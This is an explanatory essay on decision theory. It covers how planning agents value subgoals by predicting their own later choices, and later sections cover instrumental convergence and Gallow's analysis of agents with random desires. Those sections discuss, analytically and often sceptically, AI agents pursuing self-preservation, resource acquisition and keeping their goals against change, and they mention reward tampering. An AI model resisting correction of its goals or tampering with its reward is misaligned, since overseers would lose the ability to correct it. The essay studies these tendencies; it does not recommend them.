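# How planning agents choose subgoals when they predict their own future choices

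## Planning, subgoals and three ways of treating one's later choices

A planning agent chooses what to do now by working out what its actions would lead to, usually including further choices of its own. It spends much of its effort preparing for those choices by gathering information, saving resources, or giving up options it expects to misuse. Whether this preparation is worthwhile depends on what the agent will later choose. The agent therefore needs to predict its own behaviour, and decision theorists disagree about how it should use that prediction in its plan.

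Decision theory is the study of how an agent's beliefs and preferences affect what it should choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses "agent" for any entity that can deliberate and act, usually a person. Economists also apply decision theory to households and firms, and computer scientists apply it to programs.

The usual illustration comes from Homer's *Odyssey*. Ulysses is sailing home to Ithaca and must pass an island where the Sirens sing. He can have his crew tie him to the mast, and the ship will carry him past. Or he can sail unrestrained and decide, once he hears the song, whether to stay on the island or go on. Before he sets out, he would most like to hear the Sirens unrestrained and then go home. Arriving home after being tied up would be humiliating, but he much prefers that to spending his life on the island. But he knows that once he hears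 the song, he will want to stay.

### The basic terms

A decision tree represents a problem like this as branching paths. Ulysses first chooses whether to accept the ropes and, only if he refuses them, later chooses whether to stay or sail on, so his tree has two choice points and three endings. Trees can also branch on chance events, such as the weather. Ulysses at the second choice point is his *later self*, meaning the same agent at a later decision, with whatever information, preferences and abilities he has by then.

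Utility is a number that represents how much an agent prefers one outcome to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a way of measuring it that Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926 and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern later developed. We can assign utility 1 to Ulysses' best ending (getting home without ever being tied) and 0 to his worst (the island). We then offer him an imaginary lottery between these two endings and adjust the odds until he is indifferent between the lottery and the remaining ending, getting home by way of the ropes. If he is indifferent when the lottery gives him an 80% chance of the best ending, then getting home by way of the ropes has utility 0.8. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer, so 0.8 is not an absolute amount and can't be compared with another sailor's 0.8.

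The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Under the orthodox rule, an agent should take the action with the greatest expected utility.

Two more terms extend the idea to a series of choices. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action for every history or situation it may meet. A *value function* gives the expected total utility from a situation onward, on some assumption about how the agent will act from there:

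V(s, π) = Σ P(o | s, π) × u(o)

Here s is the situation, π is the policy that the agent follows from s on, o ranges over the complete courses that events might take, P is the probability of each course, and u is the total utility it brings. For Ulysses, being at sea without ropes has a value of 1 if his policy near the island is to sail on, and 0 if his policy is to stay. We can't calculate the value without specifying what he will do, and most of the disagreement about planning is over how to specify it.

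### Subgoals and self-prediction

A final goal is something that an agent wants for its own sake. An *instrumental subgoal* is a state that the agent pursues because it helps achieve something else the agent wants. In the story, getting home is Ulysses' final goal and being tied to the mast is an instrumental subgoal. We can tell them apart by asking what he would still want if being tied up no longer helped him get home. If the island were silent, he would have no use for the ropes, but he would still want to reach Ithaca.

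In *Instrumental Divergence*, a study of what an artificial agent with unknown desires would tend to choose, Gallow distinguishes what would be useful to have from what would be rational to pursue. Gallow gives the example of becoming a billionaire. The money might well help, but Gallow values the years it would take more than the wealth, and the attempt might fail. So an agent considering a subgoal has to weigh what the subgoal would require, the risk of failure and whatever else it could be doing. For Ulysses, the outcome with the ropes is 0.2 worse than the ending he likes best. Accepting that loss is worthwhile only because he expects that otherwise he would do something near the island that he now regards as a disaster.

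That expectation is a *self-prediction*, an agent's estimate of what it will choose later. In harbour, Ulysses can treat it much as he treats his estimate of the wind. He has evidence about the song and about himself, and a resolution made in harbour does not by itself guarantee what he will do once he can hear the song.

Predicting the choice Ulysses is making now would be different, because whether he calls for the ropes depends on deliberation he has not finished. Philosophers dispute whether an agent can sensibly assign a probability to an option it is still considering. Ulysses can plan without settling the dispute, because he only has to predict his later choice.

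### Working back from the last choice

*Backward induction* means solving a decision tree from its last choices to its first.

1. Go to the last choice point and ask what the agent will choose there, given the preferences it will have there. Off the island, Ulysses will prefer staying to sailing on.
2. Strike out the branch that the later self will not take, and carry the ending that remains back to the earlier choice point. "Sail without ropes" now simply means "end up on the island".
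3. Compare the options at the earlier choice point by the agent's present preferences. The ropes give 0.8 and the island gives 0, so Ulysses calls for the ropes.

The procedure uses the later self's preferences only to predict what he will do, and the present self's preferences to judge how good that is. In most textbook problems the two sets of preferences are identical, so the distinction goes unnoticed. In the Ulysses case they differ, and the choice of plan depends on that difference.

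If the prediction is uncertain, the agent weights each branch by its probability instead of ruling one out. Let q be the probability that an untied Ulysses stays. Sailing without ropes is worth 1 − q, and the ropes are better whenever q is above 0.2. On longer trees, the agent repeats these steps and has to assume that each later self will reason about the selves after it in the same way.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

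A *naive chooser* picks the plan it now likes best and assumes, without checking, that its later self will follow it. Suppose a naive Ulysses can have his crew tie him to the mast, sail untied and stay on the Sirens' island, or sail untied and go home. He likes the last plan best, so he doesn't order the crew to tie him up, and he ends up staying on the island. A naive chooser need not be ignorant of its future preferences. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, Ulysses knows what he will prefer but doesn't take it into account.

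A *sophisticated chooser* first predicts what its later self will choose, then picks the best action given that prediction. This is backward induction again, and it leads Ulysses to have himself tied to the mast. The approach assumes rather little. In *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, Thoma (2017) observes that if an agent treats its prediction of its later behaviour as certain, sophisticated choice follows from the single rule that the agent should, at every point in time, choose what it then most prefers.

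Still, sophisticated Ulysses accepts a loss that he could have avoided, since only his own later choice prevents the best outcome. Some philosophers conclude that he is not a model of rationality over time, even if his order to the crew is sensible.

A *resolute chooser* picks the best plan at the start and keeps to it even when a later self, deciding afresh, would depart from it. Taken literally, this means a resolute Ulysses sails past the island untied, hears the Sirens, and still gets home, which gives him the full utility of 1.

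It is doubtful that such a Ulysses could exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions what it would mean to choose against one's preferences to honour an old plan. If Ulysses cares about keeping his resolutions, the description of the outcomes should include that concern. He will then prefer to sail on when he is near the island, and ordinary backward induction will find the plan without any special doctrine. If he cannot help keeping to the plan, then the later choice point is not really a choice, and the decision tree is wrong to include it. The same entry adds that resolute choice differs from sophisticated choice only under conditions that Ulysses does not meet, because his attitudes change on the way. On that stricter reading, a resolute Ulysses would ask to be tied to the mast, just as a sophisticated one would.

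The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes how defenders of resoluteness reply. Edward McClennen and David Gauthier hold that we should assess the agent's whole procedure for deliberating. An action is then rational if it accords with the procedure that best serves the agent's concerns, even if a different action would serve them better at that moment. Michael Bratman argues for a general rational pressure to stick to a plan that has nothing wrong with it, and he asks the agent to consider how it will see things once the plan has ended. This test suits a dieter who will be sorry tomorrow for breaking the diet, but it applies less well to a Ulysses who stays enchanted for good, because he will never regret choosing the island.

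Thoma's objection to the argument from procedures seems decisive for cases like this one. A procedure can be best only by some standard, and here the standard is the agent's preferences, which shift. Keeping to the plan is best by the preferences Ulysses has in harbour, but by those he has within earshot of the Sirens, the best procedure would have been one that landed him on the island. Gauthier extended his account to cases of temptation in 1996 but expressed some scepticism about this a year later. His argument began with a different problem, in which the agent's preferences stay the same and another person responds to what the agent is expected to do. For example, a farmer will help with his neighbour's harvest only if he trusts the neighbour to return the favour. The argument for resoluteness is stronger there, because the same preferences can serve as the standard throughout.

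These ideas are older than their present labels. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, used Ulysses' order to his crew as an epigraph and asked whether a person who plans a lifetime's consumption will follow the plan when free to reconsider it. In general the person won't, even if everything turns out as expected, unless they discount the future at a constant rate. Strotz called someone who fails to foresee this a "spendthrift", roughly what was later called a naive chooser. Someone who does foresee it can "precommit", by closing off options or attaching a penalty to them, or can use what Strotz called consistent planning and choose "the best plan among those that he will actually follow". Consistent planning was later called sophisticated choice. Strotz treated precommitment as a separate strategy, but in Ulysses' tree the ropes are one of the initial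 options, so the sophisticated chooser precommits by picking them. Ainslie, in *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, credits Strotz as the first theorist to trace the need for such commitments to inconsistent preferences over time, and notes that Jon Elster later presented Ulysses as the archetype.

Peter Hammond, in work that began in 1976, assumed that agents make sophisticated choices and asked which agents are never worse off for doing so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he concluded that only a fully Bayesian agent, one that maximises expected utility and updates its probabilities by the standard rule, can plan to follow whichever path looks best at the start of any decision tree. If such an agent's utilities don't change and it acts as it intends, its later self will carry out its best plan, so it takes the same first step whichever of the three choosers it is.

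In his 1990 book, McClennen instead set out to defend preferences that break the Independence axiom of expected utility theory. The axiom says, roughly, that whatever two gambles have in common should not affect which one an agent prefers. An agent that breaks it can start on the best plan and then be unwilling to finish it, even though its tastes have not changed. Resolute choice lets the agent finish. Most of Hammond's critics have adopted resolute choice or attacked his notion of consistency, and the dispute is still open.

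### How a later self can differ from the present one

A later self usually has more information. If the only change in Ulysses by the time he reached the island were that he knew more, about the currents for example, then having himself tied up would be a mistake, and before sailing he should want to leave himself free to act. Strotz noted that people give things up to keep their options open because they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities, and he took this to be why precommitment is not more widespread.

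A later self can also have different preferences without any outside influence like the Sirens. In Strotz's model, preferences change only because time passes and the person gives more weight to pleasures that are now close. He compared a person over time to a family of brothers in which the eldest always divides the income from an estate. Everyone knows that each year the eldest will die and the next will take over. The brother in charge today may tie up the money in an irrevocable trust, or he may give much more of it to his favourites while he still can.

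A later self may also be unreliable, wanting exactly what the present self wants but failing to do it because it makes a mistake, chance intervenes, or someone else has taken control. Backward induction will then give the wrong prediction, because it infers the later self's choice from its preferences.

Finally, something may have changed the later self. The song changes Ulysses from outside, whereas Strotz's consumer only grows older. An agent may also be able to change itself. Gallow imagines an artificial agent in front of two buttons, each of which would replace its desires with new ones, so by pressing a button it also picks the later self that will make the next choice.

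## How the prediction of a later choice gives a subgoal its value

In the simplest case, the agent's later self wants exactly what its present self wants but knows more. Suppose a prize worth 10 lies behind one of two doors, and the agent thinks the two doors equally likely. It may open one door and keep what it finds. Before that, it may look through a window that shows where the prize is, but looking reduces its total reward by 1. Any value in looking comes from what the agent will do next, because looking does not itself bring the prize closer.

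### Fixing the plan now, or leaving part of it for later

A *fixed planner* chooses its whole sequence of actions now. Opening the left door is worth 5. Looking and then opening the left door is worth 4, because looking subtracts 1 and has no effect on which door the agent opens. The values are the same for the right door, so a fixed planner never looks.

A *flexible planner* expects its later self to see where the prize is and open that door. Looking is then worth 10 − 1 = 9, so it looks. Both planners face the same doors, odds and utilities, and differ only in what they assume about the later choice. The table shows the payoffs before subtracting 1 for looking.

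| | Prize on the left | Prize on the right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the left door | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Open the right door | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Open the better door in each case | 10 | 10 | 10 |

To put this generally, let k be something the agent may observe, a an action it may then take, and EU(a | k) the expected utility of a once the agent has observed k. A fixed planner can get no more than the maximum of an average:

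max over a of [ Σ_k P(k) × EU(a | k) ]

A flexible planner whose later self makes the best use of what it sees gets the average of a maximum:

Σ_k P(k) × [ max over a of EU(a | k) ]

The average of the maximum is always at least as large as the maximum of the average, because the best action for each observation does at least as well for that observation as any single action used for all of them. The difference is the *value of information*. Here it is 10 − 5 = 5, which is the most the agent should give up for a look.

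Each formula contains a prediction about the later self. In the fixed planner's formula it ignores what it has seen, and in the flexible planner's it uses what it has seen perfectly. An agent that expects something in between needs a third formula:

Σ_k P(k) × Σ_a P(a | k) × EU(a | k)

P(a | k) is the self-prediction, the probability that the later self will do a after observing k. In the two-door example, this is q, the chance that the later self picks the right door after looking. Looking is worth 10q − 1 and not looking is worth 5, so looking becomes a subgoal only if q exceeds 0.6. Looking is worth 7 at q = 0.8 but only 4 at q = 0.5, where the agent should open a door without looking.

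A low q can come from an unreliable window or an unreliable later self, and the agent has to account for both. Suppose the window shows the right door 90% of the time, and the later self opens the door it sees indicated with probability c and the other door otherwise. Then q = 0.9c + 0.1(1 − c), and looking is worthwhile only if c is above 0.625. If the agent doesn't look, the later self's reliability doesn't matter in this example, because both doors are equally likely to be right.

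The same subtraction gives *option value*, which is what it is worth to keep a choice open until one knows more. Suppose the look is free but only becomes possible tomorrow, and the agent can either commit to a door today or pay to keep both available. Committing is worth 5 and keeping both is worth 10q, so the agent should pay up to 10q − 5. That is 5 if it trusts its later self completely and nothing if q is 0.5. Options and information are useless here without each other: a second door is no help to an agent that will learn nothing, and learning where the prize is doesn't help an agent that has only one door left. (How many different goals would favour keeping options open is a separate question, because this example fixes the goal.)

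### Good's theorem on free information

If the look were free, a flexible planner with a reliable later self would have no reason to refuse it. The statistician I. J. Good proved a general result of this kind in a 1967 note. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) explains that Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. A horse has one probability of winning given only the name of its jockey and another given everything we know about the race. Ayer asked why we should bet by the second probability if each is correct relative to its own evidence. Good replied that an agent expects to do at least as well by acting on more evidence, provided the evidence is free.

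The proof takes three steps. Let h range over the hypotheses about the world, and let u(a, h) be the utility of action a if h is true.

1. An agent that chooses now gets max over a of [ Σ_h P(h) × u(a, h) ].
2. An agent that observes first, and then picks the best action in the light of the result k, expects Σ_k max over a of [ Σ_h P(h) × P(k | h) × u(a, h) ].
3. Exactly one result will occur, so we can split the sum in step 1 across the results without changing its value. It becomes max over a of [ Σ_k Σ_h P(h) × P(k | h) × u(a, h) ]. The two expressions now differ only in whether the maximum comes before or after the sum over k, and a sum of maxima is at least as great as the maximum of the sum.

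The gain is zero when the same action is best regardless of what the agent observes. If a bystander offered the agent 11 to walk away from both doors, it would accept the offer regardless of what it saw through the window, so looking would have no value.

In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare the argument to tax policy. A government that wants to maximise total income does at least as well by giving each state the tax regime that suits it best as by imposing one regime on the whole country. Each possible observation in the proof corresponds to one of these states.

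Versions of this argument predate Good's. Frank Ramsey sketched one in an unpublished note of the 1920s, Janina Hosiasson published a related argument about repeated bets in 1931, and L. J. Savage proved the result independently in 1954. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) restates the inequality as a lemma and offers another interpretation: "A Bayesian agent trusts a more informed version of itself". That interpretation is fair, but the proof assumes this trust as much as it establishes it, because Step 2 assumes that the later self will pick the best action by the present self's utilities.

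### What the theorem takes for granted

In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms explicitly assumes the agent is certain that, if it makes the observation, it will update its probabilities correctly and then choose the action with the highest expected utility. He contrasts this with a "compulsive loser" who draws the right conclusion from the evidence and then picks the worst option. In the two-door example, this agent has q = 0, so even a free look is worth 0 to it, while guessing is worth 5.

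Few agents can be certain that they will update correctly on new information. Neth shows in *Rational Aversion to Information* that an agent with this uncertainty can be rationally required to turn down free, relevant information. For example, students' names may carry a little evidence about the quality of their essays, but a teacher may give the names too much weight, so it can be better to mark without seeing them.

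*The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extended the theorem to evidence that leaves the agent uncertain, such as a glimpse in poor light. Skyrms then reduced the requirement on learning to a condition on self-prediction. If the agent learns that its later self will give a claim a probability of, say, 0.9, and learns nothing else, it should give the claim that same probability now. When the agent meets this condition, the theorem holds however its probabilities come to change, as long as its later self chooses well.

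Ahmed and Salow give an example in which this condition fails even though the later self makes no mistake by its own standards. A clock has one hand, sixty possible positions and no markings. After a glance, the agent can place the hand only to within one position either side of the truth. It can then pay 60 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the position is odd, or the same price for a similar bet on even. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open. Two of those are even, so the agent buys the bet on even and loses. If the hand is at an even position, the agent buys the bet on odd and also loses. An agent that doesn't look considers odd and even equally likely and buys neither bet, so it should refuse to look. If the present self learned that its later self would be two-thirds confident of an even position, it could infer that the position is odd.

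The example assumes that an agent can have perceptual evidence without being able to tell exactly what that evidence is. Ahmed and Salow accept that this view is disputed, but they point out that a supposed platitude about looking before leaping shouldn't depend on how the dispute is settled. They replace the platitude with the advice to "make your act depend on the answer to a question", and to look when looking is a way of doing that. This seems right, and it fits the formulas above, on which looking is worthwhile only if it makes the later action vary with the facts in the right way.

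The proof also assumes that gathering information changes nothing except the agent's beliefs. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure it works, which uses it up. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, adds the example of a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography. Finding out who the villain is would spoil the novel, so the reader sensibly prefers to choose without knowing.

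In another of Schwarz's examples, a reliable predictor has guessed whether you will look out of the window to see if it is raining. If the predictor guessed that you would look, a black box contains $1 and a white box is empty. If the predictor guessed that you wouldn't, the white box contains $2 and the black box is empty. The contents don't depend on the weather. You think the two guesses equally likely, and you judge an action by what it would cause, not by what it would be a sign of. If you don't look, you will take the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If you do look, you will become confident that the predictor foresaw it, and you will take the black box. That box is worth only 50 cents by your present probabilities, so you should not look.

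Finally, the later self has to share the present self's utilities. Work on persuasion studies a parallel case, in which one person decides how much to tell another, who then acts. In one example from *Axiomatic Foundations of Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), telling the second person everything cuts the first person's expected payoff from about 0.71 to 0, because the second person uses the information to get something the first dislikes. A present self could be in the same position if its later self has different tastes.

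*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) still describes the conditions for the theorem as broad and well understood, which is reasonable for an agent whose tastes and habits are stable. The theorem may fail more often for an agent that does not maximise expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such agents may pay to avoid free evidence. Lara Buchak defends these payments by distinguishing what it is rational to believe from what serves one's goals.

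### When the three choosers agree

When there are two doors and the later self is dependable, naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers all look, and each assigns looking a value of 9. The resolute chooser does not have to rely on resolve, because nothing tempts it to depart from the plan.

Naive and sophisticated choosers agree in general if three conditions hold: the agent's preferences are time-consistent, its later self reliably does what it most prefers, and nothing else in the situation responds to predictions of its choice. A naive chooser values a first action by the best complete plan that begins with it. A sophisticated chooser values the same action by the plan that its later selves will actually carry out. The sophisticated chooser's value can't be higher, because whatever the later selves do is one of the possible plans. It can be lower only if some later self departs from the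 best plan with a worse result. If preferences are time-consistent, no later self wants to do that, and a reliable later self won't do it without wanting to. The two values are therefore equal for every first action, and the choosers act alike except that they may break ties differently.

The condition about predictions is needed because backward induction picks the best action at each later choice point separately. This finds the best overall plan only if what the agent would do at one point has no effect on what happens at the others. The two-door problem meets this requirement, since the prize's location does not depend on what the agent would do if it saw the prize on the left. The harvest example does not, since the farmer's help depends on what he predicts his neighbour will do. Returning the favour is part of the neighbour's best plan beforehand, but once the farmer has helped, it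 only leaves the neighbour worse off, so resolute and sophisticated choosers choose differently. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory*, a forum essay comparing decision theories, finds that the known conflicts cluster around similar features, including whether an agent solves its problem afresh after learning something and whether its surroundings respond to its whole plan.

When all three conditions hold, self-prediction does not change the plan. The agent can ask "what would be best then?" instead of "what will I do then?" and get the same answer. Standard planning methods do this when they take the maximum over later actions, so they need no separate model of the agent. The shortcut goes wrong when a condition fails. If q is really 0.5, a naive chooser looks first, expecting 9, and gets 4 on average, while a sophisticated one opens a door at once and gets 5.

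### Passing the task to a better-placed later self

The AI researchers Ramana Kumar and Daniel Kokotajlo have turned this mechanism into a general account of instrumental subgoals. If a planner can't reach its goal with one obvious action, it can pass the task to something else, usually its own later self. It can then take steps that leave that later self closer to the goal or able to cover the remaining distance faster. One of their examples is a person who glances up from a phone while walking through a building. The person's later self then knows where the door handle is and can choose when to reach for it.

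They also claim that all the familiar subgoals that help with almost any final goal, such as acquiring resources or staying in existence, fall under a single maxim: bring about more or better planners for the current goal. An agent that stays in existence keeps a planner for its goal, and one that gathers resources gives that planner more to work with.

An obvious objection is that the maxim is trivial, since it is true by definition if "better" covers anything that brings the goal nearer and "planner" covers anything that behaves like one. Kumar and Kokotajlo largely concede this. They say they defined the terms broadly on purpose, to frame the questions of what agency is and why it is so effective, and they don't claim that the maxim is important on its own. They also agree that more detailed lists of subgoals are useful.

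That reply is honest, but it means the maxim contributes little to any particular decision. The explanation can also be reversed, so that better planning matters because it lets an agent use its resources, and nothing in the maxim shows which description is more basic. The condition for passing the task on does have content. The later self's position must improve by enough to outweigh what the agent gives up, and the later self must be likely to use that position for the present self's goal. With two doors, that means a q above 0.6. A second look that required giving up the same amount would be worth taking only if it raised q by more than 0.1, so the agent soon has reason to stop preparing and open a door. An agent that always found reason to pass the task on would never finish it, a difficulty known as the procrastination paradox.

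### What a causal diagram can rule out

The structure of a problem sometimes shows what kind of preparation could help, before anyone has put numbers to it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams, which are graphs with a node for each of the agent's decisions, each thing that contributes to its utility, and each other relevant fact. Arrows show what can affect what, and dotted arrows into a decision show what the agent will know when making it. Everitt and colleagues count an event as an instrumental goal if the agent can cause it and it would increase the agent's reward.

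An agent can have an instrumental reason to influence a fact only if the fact lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to its utility. If every path from the fact to the agent's utility runs through the agent's own later actions, its only reason to influence the fact is to make the fact more informative about something else.

Suppose the window is gone and each door has a lamp that is supposed to light up if the prize is behind that door, but the wiring is unreliable. The lamps affect the agent's utility only through its later choice of door, so the agent has a reason to repair the wiring, which would raise q. It has no reason to rig the left lamp to stay on, because that would not move the prize and would give its later self worse information. If the left lamp also released a second prize whenever it lit, the lamp would also affect the agent's utility independently of the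 later choice, and the rule would no longer apply.

A diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but cannot prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that one thing may affect another. The rule also assumes that all of the agent's decisions serve the same utility. If the later self had different preferences, the present self might want to make the lamps less informative, just as the first person in the persuasion example did better by saying nothing.

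### Sophisticated inference

Neuroscientists have drawn much the same distinction within *active inference*, a theory on which an agent acts to minimise a quantity called expected free energy. This quantity is low when the agent expects to get outcomes it prefers and to resolve its uncertainty. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2020), in *Sophisticated Inference*, call most existing versions of the theory naive because the agent in them considers what an action will lead to but not what it will believe afterwards. A sophisticated agent considers what it would believe after each possible observation and what it would then do.

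Their introductory example resembles the one with the two doors. A gambling machine has three arms. One increases the player's winnings and another reduces them, but the player doesn't know which is which. The third pays nothing but reveals the answer. The player can't switch after committing to one of the first two arms. A naive agent pulls the third arm simply because doing so resolves its uncertainty, while a sophisticated agent pulls it because it foresees that it will then know which arm to choose.

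A player whose later move depends on what the third arm has revealed expects to win the game, by ordinary expected utility and backward induction. Friston and colleagues say that the game is built to confound agents that follow Bayesian decision theory, since every sequence of moves has the same expected payoff, but that is true only of fixed sequences. They in effect allow that an agent maximising expected reward can win, because they say that sophisticated inference reduces in a limiting case to Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning, an existing method in which an agent maximises reward while planning for how its own beliefs will change.

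*Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025) gives the calculation in a compact form. In words, with lower values being better:

expected free energy of an action = − expected utility − expected information gain + average expected free energy of the agent's later actions

The last term averages over the observations the agent may make and the actions it expects to take after each one, so it contains a self-prediction in the same place as P(a | k) above. The information-gain term has no counterpart in the two-door calculation. It gives the agent some reason to look even when it expects its later self not to use what it sees. In that case, an agent that cares only about the prize would not give up anything for the window.

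## Which subgoals are favoured when the agent's goal is unknown

In the problem with two doors, we knew that the agent wanted the prize. Often we know much less about an agent's goal, but we may still expect it to pursue certain subgoals. For example, someone who wants to write novels and someone who wants to sail round the world would both benefit from having money, and both need to stay alive.

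The *instrumental convergence thesis* extends this thought to almost any final goal. Stephen Omohundro argued for a version of it in 2008, and Nick Bostrom developed it in a 2012 paper and a 2014 book. Bostrom lists five subgoals that he thinks most agents would share: staying in existence, keeping their present goals, improving their thinking, developing technology and acquiring resources. The case for keeping present goals depends on the agent predicting its own behaviour. If its desires change, its later self will probably stop working towards what it wants now, so it has a reason to prevent the change.

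Bostrom holds that an AI system more intelligent than people could have any final goal, so we shouldn't guess its goals from our own. He thinks we can still predict many of the means it would use.

The thesis combines a claim about what would help an agent with a claim about what the agent will pursue. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, as Gallow's billionaire example showed. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that agents usually have several goals at once. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

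### Drawing the agent's desires at random

To test the thesis, Gallow supposes that we know nothing about an agent's desires, draws them at random, and asks which acts they would make rational. An act counts as a convergent means if an agent with n options has a better than 1/n chance of choosing it. This threshold is low, since with ten options an act with an 11% chance of being chosen would qualify.

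The calculation uses *worlds*, meaning ways that things could turn out. D(W) measures how well world W satisfies the agent's desires, and P_A(W) is the probability of W if the agent performs act A. The expected utility of A is then

EU(A) = Σ_W P_A(W) × D(W)

Gallow makes three assumptions about the random draw:

1. We expect every world to satisfy the agent's desires to the same degree, μ.
2. For each world, D(W) is as likely to exceed μ by a given amount as to fall short of it by that amount.
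3. Learning how much the agent likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much it likes the others.

Gallow also assumes that the description of a world includes what the agent did, so no world could result from two different acts. This allows the agent to care about the act itself. For example, an agent that wants to calculate digits of π might prefer to keep calculating rather than stop to gather resources, and he thinks we shouldn't rule that out in advance.

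His Proposition 3 compares any two acts:

Pr[EU(A) > EU(B)] = Pr[EU(B) > EU(A)]

An agent with random desires is just as likely to prefer A to B as B to A. To prove this, Gallow subtracts one option's expected utility from the other's, which gives a weighted sum of independent values. Each value is symmetric around μ and the weights add up to zero, so the difference is symmetric around zero. So if an agent has only two options, neither is a convergent means, even if one of them is to collect resources.

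With three or more options, an act can have an even chance against each rival and still be the likeliest to beat them all. Proposition 4 adds the assumption that D(W) follows the same normal distribution for every world. The probability that A is the best act then increases with

‖P_A‖ = √( Σ_W P_A(W)² )

This quantity is 1 if A is certain to bring about one particular world, and it shrinks as A spreads its probability over more worlds. An act that could lead to many worlds tends to have an expected utility close to μ, because their utilities average out. An act with a certain outcome more often has a very high or very low expected utility. Suppose one act has a certain outcome, and each of two others could lead to any of four equally likely outcomes. If the agent's desires are random, the certain act will be the best of the three about 40% of the time, and each of the others about 30% of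 the time.

Proposition 5 gives a minimum chance for every act. With n acts available,

Pr[A is the best act] ≥ 1/2^(n−1)

The minimum probability that A beats all its rivals is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four. This doesn't require a normal distribution, because A beats each rival half the time and is more likely to beat the rest if it has beaten some of them. The minimum falls to less than one in a thousand for eleven acts, so it is informative only when there are few acts.

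These results give little support to most of Bostrom's list. Gallow sees no general reason why gathering resources or developing technology would leave less to chance. An agent that improves its own thinking may even leave more to chance, because it can't tell what its improved self will choose.

### Take or wait

The results change when the agent makes a series of choices. In Gallow's "Take or Wait?", the agent can take prize a today or wait until tomorrow, when it can take prize b or wait again, and so on. The game ends when it takes a prize.

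A resolute chooser compares complete plans, such as "take a today" or "wait once, then take b". Each plan leads to a certain prize, so Proposition 4 favours none of them. Only one plan takes a today and all the others begin with waiting, so a resolute chooser will probably wait.

A sophisticated chooser predicts which prize its later self will take and compares that prize with prize a, rather than choosing among whole plans. Its later self will have the same desires, so it will take the best remaining prize. Prize a has an even chance of being better than any particular later prize, but a much smaller chance of being better than all of them, so the sophisticated chooser will probably wait too.

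The sophisticated chooser's reasoning depends heavily on self-prediction, as the following calculation (not Gallow's) shows. Suppose there are five prizes, and the agent's desires for them are independent and follow the same symmetric distribution. If the agent expects its later self to choose well, it waits unless a is the best of the five, so it waits with probability 4/5. If it expects its later self to pick one of the other four prizes at random, waiting is worth only their average. By Proposition 3, a has an even chance of beating that average, so the agent waits with probability 1/2. If it expects its later self to pick the worst remaining prize, it waits only if a is the worst of all five.

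| What the agent expects its later self to take | What waiting is worth | Chance that the agent waits |
|---|---|---|
| The best remaining prize | The maximum of four values | 4/5 |
| A remaining prize at random | The average of four values | 1/2 |
| The worst remaining prize | The minimum of four values | 1/5 |

More prizes would strengthen the bias towards waiting only for an agent that expects its later self to choose the prize it prefers. With a hundred prizes, this agent waits 99% of the time, while an agent that expects its later choice to be random still waits half the time. This is option value again, except that here the goal varies.

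### Keeping one's desires

The same reasoning gives some support to Bostrom's claim about keeping one's goals. Gallow imagines an agent that will later choose between a and b. Before then, it can keep its current desires or replace them with others that would make it choose a.

If the agent cares only about whether it gets a or b, it will keep its desires when it prefers b. When it prefers a, it doesn't mind whether it keeps them, since it will get a in both cases.

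The agent may also care about whether its desires change. Three values then matter:

- D(keep, a), for keeping its desires and getting a
- D(keep, b), for keeping its desires and getting b
- D(change, a), for changing its desires and getting a

It never gets b after changing its desires, so the value of that combination is irrelevant. If it keeps its desires, its later self will choose whichever of a and b it likes better, so the agent keeps them if

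max[ D(keep, a), D(keep, b) ] > D(change, a)

Gallow concludes only that the chance of this is more than 50%. If the three values are independent and follow the same continuous distribution, the chance is exactly 2/3, because each value is equally likely to be the largest and keeping is favoured in two of those three cases.

This figure also assumes that the later self will choose well if its desires stay the same. If the agent expected to choose between a and b at random, keeping its desires would be worth the average of two values, and the chance of keeping them would fall to 1/2. So the agent prefers to keep its desires, even if it doesn't value them for their own sake, because a later self that shares them will choose by them, whereas the choice of a later self with new desires is unrelated to what the agent wants now.

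The bias depends on what the change would do. The agent with two buttons, for example, wants only to press the left one as often as possible. Pressing it will make the agent want to press the right one instead, but to avoid the change it would have to give up the very thing it wants. (Whether a designer can build an agent that protects its utility function, or ignores it, is a separate question.)

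### More choices without a better chance of survival

An agent that tends to keep its choices open need not tend to keep itself alive. Gallow gives a counterexample in which an agent can either take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives the roulette, it faces the same two options again.

Only one plan takes the safe option immediately, and every other plan starts with a round of roulette. If a resolute agent is equally likely to adopt any plan, it will probably play. A sophisticated agent is also more likely to play than not. If there were only one round, the two options would be equally likely by Proposition 3, but the prospect of choosing again after surviving makes playing more attractive, just as the later prizes made waiting more attractive.

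Gallow adds that the sophisticated agent is more likely than the resolute one to take the safe option. This difference seems to come from his assumption that the resolute agent is equally likely to adopt any plan. Under Proposition 4 the plans aren't equally likely, because only the safe one has a certain outcome. As the previous section showed, both agents will take the same first step if they have the same fixed desires, maximise expected utility and can rely on their later selves.

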